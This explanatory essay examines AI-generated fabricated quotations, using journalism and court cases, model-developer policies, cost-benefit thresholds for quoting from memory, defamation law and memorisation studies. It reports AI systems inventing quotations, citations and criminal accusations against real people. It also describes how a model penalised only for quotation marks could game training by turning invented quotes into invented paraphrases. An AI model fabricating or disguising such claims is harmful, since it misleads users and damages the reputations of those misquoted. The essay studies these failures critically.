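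Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, became suspicious of Vandermeersch's article about "Journalism 2050", a special issue of the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). The article quoted eight journalists, academics and commentators, but van den Bos could not find the quotations in the issue or anywhere else. He then went through the newsletter. Emily Bell, one of the eight, writes in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that 15 of its 53 posts contained AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations.

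*NRC* published the story about its own former editor, Peter Vandermeersch. Mediahuis suspended him, The Journal reported in *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. He had known for months that some of the quotations were faulty and had not corrected them, according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026).

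In his apology, *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch wrote that he had used AI tools to summarise reports and had worked from the summaries, trusting that they were accurate. He said he had put words into people's mouths: "I should have presented them as paraphrases." Some of the quotations reflected his own interpretation of what people had said. He also acknowledged that he had often warned colleagues about this mistake.

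Bell answered that "these words could not have been paraphrased because they did not exist". The article had quoted her on "immersive knowledge", and she spent some time looking for any occasion when she might have talked about it. Google's AI search summary sent her to a speech by someone else, who had quoted her on a different subject.

Bell is right about the quotation attributed to her. There was no original remark to paraphrase, so the sentence would have been just as false in indirect speech. Vandermeersch's explanation could still hold for some of the other quotations. According to the Irish Times, he failed to check the quotations if the AI tools made them up, and he broke a further journalistic standard if he turned indirect speech into direct speech. Paraphrasing would have fixed only the quotations based on real remarks. Łukasz Koterba reported in Press.pl's *Sztuczna, kusząca,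 niebezpieczna* (2026) that by December 2026 nobody had found sources for dozens of the quotations in Vandermeersch's articles from late 2025 and early 2026.

A lawyer in Delaware tried the repair that Vandermeersch described. Lori Will, a judge on the state's Court of Chancery, set out the events in her July 2026 order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. On 22 January the lawyer filed a brief that he had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later the other side pointed out that it contained invented citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The next day he admitted that he hadn't verified the citations, and he filed a corrected brief that kept the false statements without quotation marks.

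For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real case from 2002, for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have financial interests aligned with it. Will read the case, which was about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit, and found no such principle. When the other side objected again, the lawyer insisted that his authorities were real and supported his arguments. Will wrote that he had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis", and ordered him and his firm to explain why she should not punish them.

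In November the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, according to Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026). The firm already had a policy on checking AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics, and the lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee.

By deleting the quotation marks, he withdrew the claim that the courts had used those exact words. He still claimed that they had laid down those principles, which mattered much more to the case, and removing the marks would not correct that claim if it was false.

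Paraphrasing also makes the error harder to find. Anyone can search a court judgment for a quoted sentence and see within seconds that it isn't there. To check a paraphrase, someone has to find the right passage, read it and decide whether it supports the claim. Lawyers have opponents who are paid to do this, but most people who ask a chatbot about a remark have nobody to check it for them.

A developer could produce the same result by accident. If training penalises a model only for unverified quotation marks, the model can avoid the penalty by turning each invented quotation into an invented paraphrase. Under the test above, the model should start with the information it has about the occasion and what the person claimed there, and write a sentence no more specific than that. If that information gives no good reason to believe the person ever said such a thing, the model should not attribute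 a paraphrase to them.

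## The view that a model should quote from memory and say how sure it is

A paraphrase is little help to someone trying to identify a quotation. People often give a chatbot only a fragment, such as half a sentence and a name that may be wrong. Suppose someone asks which general said that plans never survive the first battle, and thinks it was Eisenhower. A model could answer: "That sounds like Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian field marshal. The usual English version is 'No plan survives contact with the enemy', but he put it less neatly and I don't remember his exact words."

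The user now has a name to look up, a phrase to search for and a warning not to print the phrase as Moltke's. A model that could only paraphrase would mostly restate the user's question, and one that refused to attribute the line would leave the user with Eisenhower as the source.

On this view, a model may put remembered words in quotation marks without having the source, as long as it says honestly how sure it is. People do this in conversation, and nobody calls it lying when a friend says "I think it was Moltke, something like this". A misquotation deceives because readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are exact, which the writer can't vouch for. Stating the uncertainty prevents that misunderstanding and still gives readers the words. If the model declines to answer instead, the user can't tell whether it was 85% sure of the line or had no idea.

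### OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value requires a model to give a truthful account of its knowledge and actions, and to admit where it is unsure. A model that gives a half-remembered quotation without expressing any doubt clearly falls short of that.

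Published accounts of the updated Model Spec describe no rule about quotation marks or half-remembered wording. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, and quotation seems to be one of them. This general principle doesn't favour quoting from memory and stating a level of confidence, because a model can also be truthful about its uncertainty by paraphrasing or declining to answer.

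Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that, under the new version of the Model Spec, a model should keep what a user said separate from what it has inferred. If something is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask. OpenAI wrote this for models that remember earlier conversations with the user, but the same distinction applies to quotations. When a model rebuilds a sentence from its gist, the wording is an inference, even if it looks like something the speaker said. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A wrong quotation in a user's request is such a premise.

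The October 2025 version had an example that fits quotations better. OpenAI (2025) listed sharing "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the errors a model might make, noted that social media could amplify it, and included expressing uncertainty among the remedies. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that OpenAI had replaced that category of error with a broader one, failures that originate with the model.

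OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In its own tests of compliance with an earlier version, GPT-4o scored 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those scores cover the whole range of behaviour in the Spec, so a model could score well and still misquote people.

### Four kinds of confidence

A quotation usually makes four claims at once: that this person said it, in these words, with this meaning, on this occasion. A model can be nearly certain of one and guessing at another. On 13 May 1940 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons, "I have nothing to offer but blood, toil, tears and sweat." A model with one doubt about that line could mark it in these ways:

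| What is in doubt | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| The speaker | "'I have nothing to offer but blood, toil, tears and sweat' comes from a speech in the House of Commons in May 1940, and I think the speaker was Churchill." |
| The wording | "In May 1940 Churchill told the Commons that he could offer only hardship. From memory, he said 'blood, toil, tears and sweat', but I may have a word wrong." |
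| The sense | "In May 1940 Churchill told the Commons, 'I have nothing to offer but blood, toil, tears and sweat.' I'm not sure whether he meant this for the whole country or for his new ministers." |
| The source | "Churchill said, 'I have nothing to offer but blood, toil, tears and sweat.' I believe it was in his first Commons speech as prime minister." |

The doubt about the sense is reasonable, because Churchill told the House that he was repeating what he had said to the people joining his government.

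By contrast, the word "supposedly" in "Churchill supposedly said something like 'blood, sweat and tears'" casts doubt on who said it, which is the most certain part of the claim. A careful reader might waste time checking whether Churchill said it at all and never look at the wording.

The phrase "often attributed to" causes a similar problem. It literally means that people often credit a line to someone, but writers often use it to hint that the attribution is false. A model that is merely unsure who said something should write "I think it was" and keep "often attributed to" for lines that many people credit to someone on poor evidence.

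Some arithmetic shows how much a single hedge can hide. Suppose a model is 95% sure of the speaker, 90% sure of the wording and 80% sure of the source. If those errors were independent, the chance that all three are right would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%. A hedge that fits the whole package makes the speaker sound much more doubtful than he is. (The errors aren't really independent, since a model that has the wrong speaker almost certainly has the wrong source too.)

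### How quotation sites label doubt

People who collect quotations already have ways to label doubtful ones. Wikiquote, a volunteer-edited sister site of Wikipedia, cites a book, speech or interview for most of a person's quotations. It lists doubtful ones under "Disputed" and those that belong to somebody else under "Misattributed", usually with a note on where the line came from.

Quote Investigator, a website by the researcher who writes as Garson O'Toole, gives its verdicts in ordinary sentences instead of using such a fixed set of headings. Each article takes a single saying and lists its early appearances in print by date, with the wording of each. O'Toole may then credit someone firmly or tentatively, or report that he found no substantive evidence that the famous person said it.

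Both sites cover the line that insanity is doing the same thing over and over again and expecting different results, which people often credit to Albert Einstein. Wikiquote lists it under "Misattributed" on Einstein's page. O'Toole traced close versions to 1981, in material from addiction support groups, and found the line credited to Einstein only in later sources. Wikiquote's label is quicker to read, but O'Toole's article is more useful to anyone who wants to know what to write instead.

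Wikiquote's headings mostly concern who said a quotation. "Disputed" does not show whether the wording is reliable, and a famous misquotation with the right speaker fits none of the three labels well, so editors have to explain it in a note. O'Toole's dated list handles changes of wording much better because it shows how the sentence changed over time. The best compromise for a model is probably to use a short label that identifies which part of the quotation is in doubt, and to give the history if the user asks.

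A model also shouldn't use these labels for quotations it hasn't checked. When a Wikiquote editor cites a speech, readers can check it. A model working from memory has only its own estimate, so it should not call a quotation "sourced". It also should not call one "disputed" just because it is unsure, since that suggests people have disagreed about it. If it has learned that researchers traced a line to someone else, it can say so, and that report may deserve its own label.

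### A rule for when to quote

How sure should a model be before it quotes? The answer depends on what a mistake would cost and on how good the alternative is. Suppose that a correct quotation is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs 4, and a paraphrase is worth 0.6 on average, allowing for the paraphrases that turn out to be wrong. These numbers are only illustrative. If *p* is the probability that the wording is right, quoting beats paraphrasing when

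*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0.6

The left side simplifies to 5*p* − 4, so quoting beats paraphrasing only when *p* is above 0.92. Quoting beats saying nothing when *p* is above 0.80. A model that compared quoting only with saying nothing would therefore quote too often, because it would quote when *p* is between 0.80 and 0.92, where a paraphrase is better.

The threshold is harder to meet for longer quotations. A model has a 92% chance of getting a twelve-token sentence right only if it gets each token right about 99.3% of the time. Fluent recall also isn't enough, because *p* is the probability that the person said these words. A model may recite "Nice guys finish last" the same way every time and still be misquoting Durocher, who didn't say it in those words.

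More generally, if a wrong quotation costs *c* and a paraphrase is worth *v*, the model should quote when *p* is above (*v* + *c*)/(1 + *c*). Changing the setting changes both numbers:

| Use | Cost of a wrong quotation | Value of a paraphrase | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a half-remembered line | 0.5 | 0.2 | 47% |
| A wedding toast | 1 | 0.3 | 65% |
| An ordinary answer | 4 | 0.6 | 92% |
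| A court filing | 50 | 0.8 | 99.6% |

A model needs little confidence to quote a line for someone trying to place it, because that person will check the answer anyway and a paraphrase gives them almost nothing to search for. A toast needs the charm of the original words, and a guest who catches a small slip will probably forgive it. In a court filing, the legal point usually matters more than the phrasing, so a paraphrase loses little, while a wrong quotation can cost a lawyer money and damage their reputation. Hardly any quotation from memory will reach the 99.6% confidence required there, so for court filings this rule gives the same result as the strict one.

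Assigning the same level of harm to every misquotation in a given setting is crude. One wrong preposition does much less harm than an invented boast. A model should usually need less confidence to include a quotation in a toast, but not when the quotation attributes a cruel joke to a living person.

The calculation so far compares a paraphrase with an unlabelled quotation. Suppose that, in an ordinary answer, a labelled quotation is worth 0.9 if it is right, because the user still has to check it, and −1.5 if it is wrong, because the user was warned. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

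The labelled quotation is then worth 0.9*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*), or 2.4*p* − 1.5. It is worth more than a paraphrase when *p* is above 87.5%, and more than a bare quotation until *p* reaches about 96%. At 90%, the labelled quotation is worth 0.66, the paraphrase 0.6 and the bare quotation 0.5.

Labels are therefore worth adding only within a fairly narrow range of confidence, at least in ordinary answers. If users skip the label, the penalty for a wrong quotation returns to 4, and the labelled version is slightly worse than the bare one at every level of confidence. Much of the case for this view therefore depends on whether readers take the labels into account.

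The rule also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. If a model's reported confidence is 97% for a group of quotations but only 80% of them are right, quoting them without labels has an average value of zero, and paraphrasing them all would have been better.

### When the user brings a wrong quotation

Suppose a manager asks a model to write a speech for her sales team that includes Churchill's line, "I can promise you only blood, sweat and tears." She has the right speaker and roughly the right meaning, but the wrong words. The model can be nearly certain of the correct wording, because Churchill's speech is famous and there is an official record of the debate.

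The model should put Churchill's own words in the draft and tell her so in one sentence outside it: "I've used what Churchill said in 1940, 'I have nothing to offer but blood, toil, tears and sweat', which is a little different from the popular version." Without the note, she may say the popular line on the day out of habit, because she may know it by heart. The note doesn't need to explain how the phrase changed. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's new Spec has a rule against turning a request for help into a lecture the user didn't want.

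The correction is worth making because she is about to repeat the line to a roomful of people as Churchill's. If she had only mentioned "his blood, sweat and tears speech" while asking what year he gave it, the model could just tell her the year.

If the model only suspects the wording is wrong, it should leave the user's version in the draft and say she should check it. Swapping in another doubtful version would be worse, because she would reasonably assume the model had fixed the problem. If the quotation is attributed to the wrong person, the correction should be more prominent. For example, if she asks for Einstein's line about insanity, the model should replace his name with "as the saying goes" and tell her why.

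If she replies that everyone knows it as "blood, sweat and tears" and she would rather have that, the choice is hers. Under the passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec, a model may point out things the user has overlooked, but should not treat its guess about what she would decide on reflection as her decision.

In print, the model could take out the quotation marks. In a speech, listeners can't see punctuation and will take whatever follows "as Churchill said" as a quotation. The model could instead write "Churchill offered Britain blood, sweat and tears", which is a fair paraphrase even though it omits "toil". It could also leave Churchill out and write "This year is going to take blood, sweat and tears", which is ordinary English and needs no attribution.

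If she still wants "As Churchill said", the model should write it that way and not bring the matter up again. She knows about the error, and it doesn't harm Churchill or anyone in the room. If the false wording changed what someone meant or damaged a living person, or if the text were going to a court, the model should instead write a faithful paraphrase and explain in a sentence why it hasn't used the quotation. The Spec's value of care, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, covers the people who appear in a piece of work and those who rely on it, as well as the user.

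The user may also have given an earlier instruction that conflicts with the current request. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. OpenAI counts both ordering it without comment and refusing as mistakes. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception. By the same reasoning, if the manager had told the model last month to keep every quotation in her speeches exact, it should ask whether she means to make an exception for Churchill.

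### Hedging as noise

The most common complaint about this policy is that it would fill every answer with caveats. Companies already treat excess caveats as a defect. In March 2026, for instance, OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model partly to cut unnecessary caveats that interrupted conversations.

A caveat on every quotation also fails to show the reader which ones are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 quotations and 10 are wrong. If it hedges all 100, the caveats don't help the reader find the 10. If it hedges only 15, including 8 of the wrong ones, the reader can find most of the errors by checking those 15, and only 2 of the other 85 are wrong.

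Defenders of labelling can therefore accept the complaint and say that hedges belong only where confidence is low. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a sensible rule of thumb, which was to mention uncertainty when, and only when, it would or should affect what the user does. A model shouldn't hedge "To be, or not to be". If it doubts only a word in the middle of a line, it shouldn't hedge about who said the line.

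The more serious complaint is that always being able to write "something like" gives a model an excuse to guess. It could invent a plausible sentence for a politician, add that the wording may not be exact, and appear honest. But that caveat would be false, because it implies that the politician said something similar when the model has no evidence of any such remark.

The numbers above give some protection against this. A labelled quotation in an ordinary answer is better than silence only if it has at least a 62.5% chance of being right, so the model should leave out a 20% guess however it is labelled. This works only if the penalty for a hedged error is large enough. A developer who set that penalty near zero to encourage openness would reward guessing.

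Labels also don't help when someone wants a quotation as evidence for what the model has just told them. In *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, an online forum discussion, one commenter says they often double-check models' claims by asking for supporting quotations or excerpts, and that the models do something closer to lying. This is one person's experience, but the problem would remain even if the models labelled every line honestly. A quotation from memory comes from the same model as the claim it is meant to support, so the two can easily be wrong together. The user needs the document, and if the model can't provide it, it should say that it has no quotation to offer as evidence.

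## The view that a model should hold back from putting words in a real person's mouth

A user who accepts a quotation that a model gives from memory, even one with a caveat, risks someone else's reputation. The user benefits if the words are right, but if they are wrong, much of the harm falls on the supposed speaker, who never agreed to appear in the answer and may never find out about it. People who give this the most weight think a model in doubt should leave out the person's words, and sometimes the name as well.

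### The cost to the person quoted

In *AI Hallucinated Me. If You Are a Writer, It May Hallucinate You*, Sableman (2026), a media lawyer, describes learning from a Google Alert that an article about a celebrity libel case had quoted him. He had never said the words, and they were wrong about a basic point of libel law. The article called him "a nationally recognized media attorney" and cited a piece under his name in blue, underlined text that looked like a link but wasn't one. He concluded that someone had used AI to produce the page as clickbait, and that the program had made up the quotation to fit the article's mistaken argument.

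Two of his partners tracked down the publisher and got the quotation removed. The site also credited him with a second invented quotation, closer to what he had written, which the publisher refused to take down until the firm invoked his rights under UK data protection law. Most people don't have a law firm to do this for them. An alert also finds only public pages, so it would miss an invented quotation in a chatbot's answer to a single user.

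In March 2023 the law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT about a man he had publicly accused of arranging fraudulent court orders. As he recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, ChatGPT responded that the man had pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Volokh knew of no such plea or any prosecution. When he asked for sources, ChatGPT produced quotations credited to The Guardian, Reuters and The Washington Post, but he could find none of them. He thought such quotations were especially likely to deceive readers and damage the people they described.

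An invented quotation can wrong the person it is attributed to as well as the person it describes. A newer version of ChatGPT told Volokh that a former law school dean had gone to prison for tax fraud, and it quoted a named federal prosecutor about the sentence. Volokh could not trace the case or the quotation. If both were false, the answer defamed the dean and falsely quoted the prosecutor about a crime that never happened.

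Volokh also asked ChatGPT some questions that other writers had asked it, and got different answers. So someone who suspects a chatbot is misquoting them can't find out what it tells other people just by asking it.

The previous section's rule for when to quote left out harm to the person quoted. In an ordinary answer, it counted a wrong quotation as a loss of 4 to the user and a paraphrase as a gain of 0.6, so a model needed 92% confidence in the wording. If a wrong quotation also harms the person quoted by 15, the total loss is 19 and the threshold rises to (0.6 + 19)/(1 + 19), or 98%. The 15 is made up, but the number should be positive. It should be close to zero when a user is trying to place a half-remembered line and will look it up, and much larger when the words are going into print.

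Paraphrasing doesn't help if the model doubts that the person said anything of the kind. It should then leave them out altogether.

A model can help write a quotation for someone who will approve it before release, provided that it marks the quotation as a draft for approval. Press officers routinely do this for executives and politicians, who make the words their own by approving them. A model can't do the same for a campaigner who wants a supportive quotation from a mayor who hasn't been asked.

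### Whether it matters who the person is

Dead people can't deny a false quotation, though they also can't lose a job over it. American law gives them little protection because, as Volokh notes, a false statement about a dead person is not technically libel. Philosophers disagree about whether the dead can be wronged. Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that some of a person's interests, including the interest in a good name, survive them, so a lie can harm someone who has died. Followers of Epicurus answer that only the living can be harmed.

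German courts have taken a position closer to Feinberg's. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court let stand a ban on Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, whose ambitious main character resembled the actor Gustaf Gründgens, who had died in 1963. The court held that human dignity remains protected after death, but that the need for protection fades as the memory of the person fades.

A model's duty to the person it quotes seems to weaken as time passes after that person's death. A false quotation from someone who died last year can hurt their family, while nobody close to Marcus Aurelius is alive to be hurt by one. Misquoting him still misleads readers about what he thought, so the duty to be accurate remains.

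Public figures can usually answer a false quotation, since reporters will print the denial, but private people often can't. American libel law reflects this by requiring public figures to prove knowing falsehood or recklessness, as Masson had to, while private plaintiffs usually need to show only negligence. Models have another reason to be careful with private people, because few of their words are on record. If a model produces a fluent quotation from a shop owner whom a local paper interviewed once, the quotation is almost certainly made up.

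The public also has a claim to know what officials said. A model that declined to report a minister's promises would protect the minister and harm voters. A model that holds back should therefore refuse to guess at an official's words but still report what the official is known to have said.

In the 1960s, the pitcher Warren Spahn sued over an admiring children's biography that invented dialogue for him and exaggerated his war heroism. New York's courts ruled for him under a state law against using a person's name for trade without consent. They accepted that the book praised him, but found that he did not have to tolerate a largely fictional account of his life.

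Spahn's objection carries over to quotations. People are entitled to decide what they will stand for, and a noble sentence can commit them to a cause they reject. Whether a quotation is flattering also depends on the audience, since one that makes a senator look brave to one party can end her career in the other. A model usually can't predict the effect, so it shouldn't lower its standard because a line sounds kind, though it should raise it when the words would plainly do damage, such as a confession or a slur.

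### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes some of the instructions it gives its models. These include system prompts, which the model reads before the user's first message in every conversation in Anthropic's apps. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, contains a prompt with two rules relevant to quotation.

Under the first, Claude "avoids persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures." It also avoids creative writing about real, named public figures. The rule on quotations is narrow. It covers only public figures, although private people are more vulnerable, and only persuasive content, although an invented quotation in a plain factual answer may fool more readers. A more general instruction in the same prompt helps to fill the gap by telling Claude to say so when it states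 a name or fact it can't verify, and to say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one.

Under the second rule, Claude must not reproduce any part of a song lyric, a poem, or a passage from a book or article. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt. If Claude isn't sure how old a work is, it declines. Once it has declined a request, it also declines narrower or reworded versions, and offers to describe or analyse the work instead.

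Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared this prompt with that of the previous model, Fable 5, and found that the section on lyrics and passages was new. He doubted the timing was a coincidence, because within days of the change, news had broken that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of song lyrics. If he is right, the rule exists to limit copying, and its effect on the accuracy of quotations is incidental.

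Anthropic released its newest model, Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On the same day, the company updated the prompts of two models it still offers. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) both keep the rule on fictional quotes word for word, but neither has the rule on passages. The rule on fictional quotes therefore looks like settled policy, while whether the rule on passages applies depends on which model a user has picked.

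The Opus 5 prompt also gives Claude alternatives to inventing quotations. When a user asks about a politician, Claude is to describe what the person has "actually said and done", favourable or not. When a user wants a persuasive essay, Claude is to write the best case the position's defenders would make and attribute it to them. A leaflet for rent control can therefore present the argument as its supporters' and leave a blank where the campaign can add a real quotation.

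These pages are an incomplete guide to how Claude behaves. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of each prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the other versions, and updates to the prompts don't apply to developers who build on Claude through its API. A model can also fail to follow its prompt.

### Knowing the words and paraphrasing anyway

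The rule on passages is stricter than copyright law. Copyright protects an author's wording, but anyone may restate the facts and ideas. American law also permits fair use, which depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying, how much the writer takes and whether it damages the market for the original. A critic who quotes one sentence of a novel to discuss it is usually safe. The cut-off date is also cautious, since by 2026 American copyright had expired on lyrics and poems published before 1931.

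The wording also exempts old works only if they are lyrics or poems, so a model that follows it literally might refuse to quote a sentence from *On the Origin of Species* (1859), which is presumably not what the company wants. The prompt doesn't define "passage" either, so it is unclear whether one sentence of Frank Graham's 1946 column about Durocher would count.

Under the policies described so far, a model paraphrases because it has no text to copy from or isn't sure enough of the wording. Under Anthropic's second rule, it may also paraphrase a sentence it could recite perfectly. The main effect on readers is that they can no longer tell from a paraphrase whether the model knows the exact wording. They might even mistake the model's wording for the author's.

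Suppose someone asks Claude how George Orwell's *1984* begins. If Claude answers that it is a bright, cold day in April and the clocks are striking thirteen, it uses no quotation marks, but nearly all the words are Orwell's. A model that has memorized a passage will easily slip into this kind of near-copy, which is neither a proper quotation nor a proper paraphrase. Claude would do better to answer: "The first sentence describes clear, chilly spring weather, then clocks striking an hour that ordinary clocks don't have. That's my paraphrase. I can't reproduce the line here, but it opens chapter one."

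Labeling the paraphrase matters because a user who may want to cite Orwell needs to know that these aren't his words. Pointing to the chapter matters even more than usual, because Claude will refuse to give the original if the user asks for it to check the paraphrase. "I can't reproduce the line" is the honest reason for refusing. If Claude claimed to have forgotten the sentence, it would be telling a small lie to comply with a copyright rule, and users would learn to distrust it when it really had forgotten.

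### What the law covers

*Masson* involved a journalist who had tapes and could be asked what she knew. In lawsuits over chatbots, courts have to apply the same body of law to a company whose program wrote the words without anyone at the company reading them.

*Walters v. OpenAI* arose from an exchange in 2023, when a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT told him that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling the group's money. When Riehl asked for the text of the complaint, ChatGPT made some up. Walters had nothing to do with that lawsuit. Riehl checked the claim and published nothing.

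A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings he had seen and how quickly he found it was false. It also found that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault and had no damages he could recover. A plaintiff would have had a better case if the false accusation against them had reached the public.

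Later plaintiffs complained of accusations that did spread, or that continued after they had objected. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had linked him to the US Capitol riot, and Meta settled that August. In October, he sued Google over other accusations. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over a search summary that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. These cases are mainly about invented facts about the plaintiffs, rather than words a model attributed to them, as happened to Sableman.

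Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, brought a class action accusing Grammarly, which sells writing software, of using journalists' names without their consent. The wrong in such a claim is the commercial use of the name. The claim could therefore succeed without a false quotation or a damaged reputation, and even if all the software's advice was sound. The book in Spahn's case both used his name to sell copies and invented things for him to say.

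Companies therefore face more legal risk from falsely accusing someone, or from selling a product with someone's name on it, than from an ordinary misquotation. A professor wrongly credited with a dull sentence in a private chat will almost never have grounds to sue. A developer who based the model's standard on the risk of being sued would leave most of the people discussed in this section unprotected.

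### Fiction, satire and role-play

Inventing words for real people is an old and often respectable practice. Plato wrote speeches for Socrates, and comedians write them for presidents. A writer who asserts a quotation presents the words as evidence of what someone said, whereas a writer of open fiction asks readers to imagine them. Such fiction is honest as long as readers know it is fiction.

In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a parody of a liquor advertisement, with an invented interview in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken encounter with his mother. In small print at the foot of the page, the magazine labeled it a parody not to be taken seriously. Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the ad as describing facts. In 1988 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the damages he had won for emotional distress.

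The small print worked because it was on the same page as the joke, and because the joke was too outrageous to believe. Milder satire can be taken for a real quotation when people repeat it without the label. In September 2008 Tina Fey, playing Sarah Palin on *Saturday Night Live*, said "I can see Russia from my house!" Palin had actually said in a television interview that you can see Russia from land in Alaska. Viewers knew the sketch was comedy, but Fey's line was short, plausible and close to what Palin had said, and many people now remember it as Palin's.

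A paraphrase can lose its label even when the label is right beside it. In *The Friends of Voltaire* (1906), Evelyn Beatrice Hall summed up Voltaire's attitude to a persecuted author as "I disapprove of what you say, but I will defend to the death your ...". She labelled the line as his attitude but wrote it in the first person and in quotation marks, and people have attributed it to Voltaire ever since. A notice at the top of a chat is even easier to lose, since users copy the part they like.

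A label marking words as invented has to be inside the sentence itself to survive copying. A model can write "the Lincoln in this sketch complains that…" instead of using the first person, or put a name such as "Imaginary Lincoln" before every line of a script. It should avoid the format of a quotation card, in which a polished sentence is followed by a dash and a real name. Implausible content can also help, since readers are unlikely to believe that Lincoln complained about his phone's battery but could easily believe that he wrote a fine sentence about liberty. A useful check is whether a stranger who saw only the most quotable line would believe the person really said it.

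In role-play, if a student asks a simulated Darwin whether he really said something, the model should drop the role and answer the question.

Anthropic's instruction to avoid creative writing about real public figures is broad. It prevents plausible fakes, but it also discourages the kind of satire that the Supreme Court protected in Hustler v. Falwell. A narrower rule against lines that could pass as real would keep most of the benefit. But the model would have to judge plausibility every time, and a company could reasonably prefer an instruction that is easier to follow.

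### Leaving out the name

The main objection to holding back is that people deserve credit for what they say. If a model is uncertain who made an argument and writes "some people argue", the author gets no credit and readers have a harder time finding the author's work. Because models recall famous people best, a rule that drops doubtful names would also omit a graduate student more often than Einstein.

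Part of the reply is that a false quotation doesn't give credit to the person it names. Sableman gained nothing from being called a nationally recognised attorney when the quotation attributed to him a mistake he hadn't made. Crediting the wrong person also deprives the right one of credit, and sends anyone tracing the idea to the wrong books.

A model can leave out a person's words and still give their name. "Adrienne Lehrer studied how accurately newspapers quote people" credits her and gives the reader something to search for, without attributing any wording to her. If the model is unsure even of that, it can offer the name as a lead: "This may come from Lehrer's work on press quotations, but check before you cite her." The risk to Lehrer is small because the model claims little and asks the reader to verify it.

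When the name is little better than a guess, the objection has some force, because an author may go uncredited. But the model can still write "I don't know who first made this argument", which lets the reader know there is someone to look for. "Some people argue" suggests that the idea has no particular author, and giving no attribution lets the reader assume that the model came up with it. If attributing an accusation or opinion to someone would hurt them, the model shouldn't offer a guessed name even as a lead, since a reader may remember the name but not that it was a guess.

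## Whether models know which wordings they remember

A model can hold back when in doubt, or say how sure it is of a quotation, only if it can recognise its own uncertainty. The strict rule on quotation marks does not require this ability. Much of the disagreement between these views therefore depends on whether a model can distinguish a sentence it has memorised from one it is putting together from the gist.

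The evidence so far suggests that models can tell roughly what they know, but not precisely enough to decide when to use quotation marks. None of it comes from testing them directly on the wording of quotations.

### How much models can recite

Cooper and colleagues gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated how likely the models were to produce the next 50 exactly. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from a collection of nearly 200,000 books. But passages it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91% of the first Harry Potter novel, compared with 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey.

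If a model has a 1% chance of reproducing a 50-token passage, that is strong evidence that it has stored the passage, but a user who asked for it would nearly always get different words. The passages that Llama had at least an even chance of getting right covered only 43% of the Harry Potter novel. So a model can fairly be said to have memorised a book and still misquote much of it more often than not, at least in passages of this length.

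Famous quotations are repeated so often that a model can memorise them without seeing the book they appear in. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, and when Cooper and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it could reproduce only four short stretches. These were famous quotations that also appear all over the internet, including passages from the King James Bible and part of Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. The seven largest models they tested had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain widely quoted lines. This supports letting models quote famous lines from memory, as long as the lines aren't famous misquotations.

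These tests also give a model more of the source text than most users do. The share of *Beloved* that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompt grew from 50 tokens of the novel to 800. Someone who asks what Morrison wrote about memory supplies none of the preceding text, so the model may fail to produce a passage it has stored.

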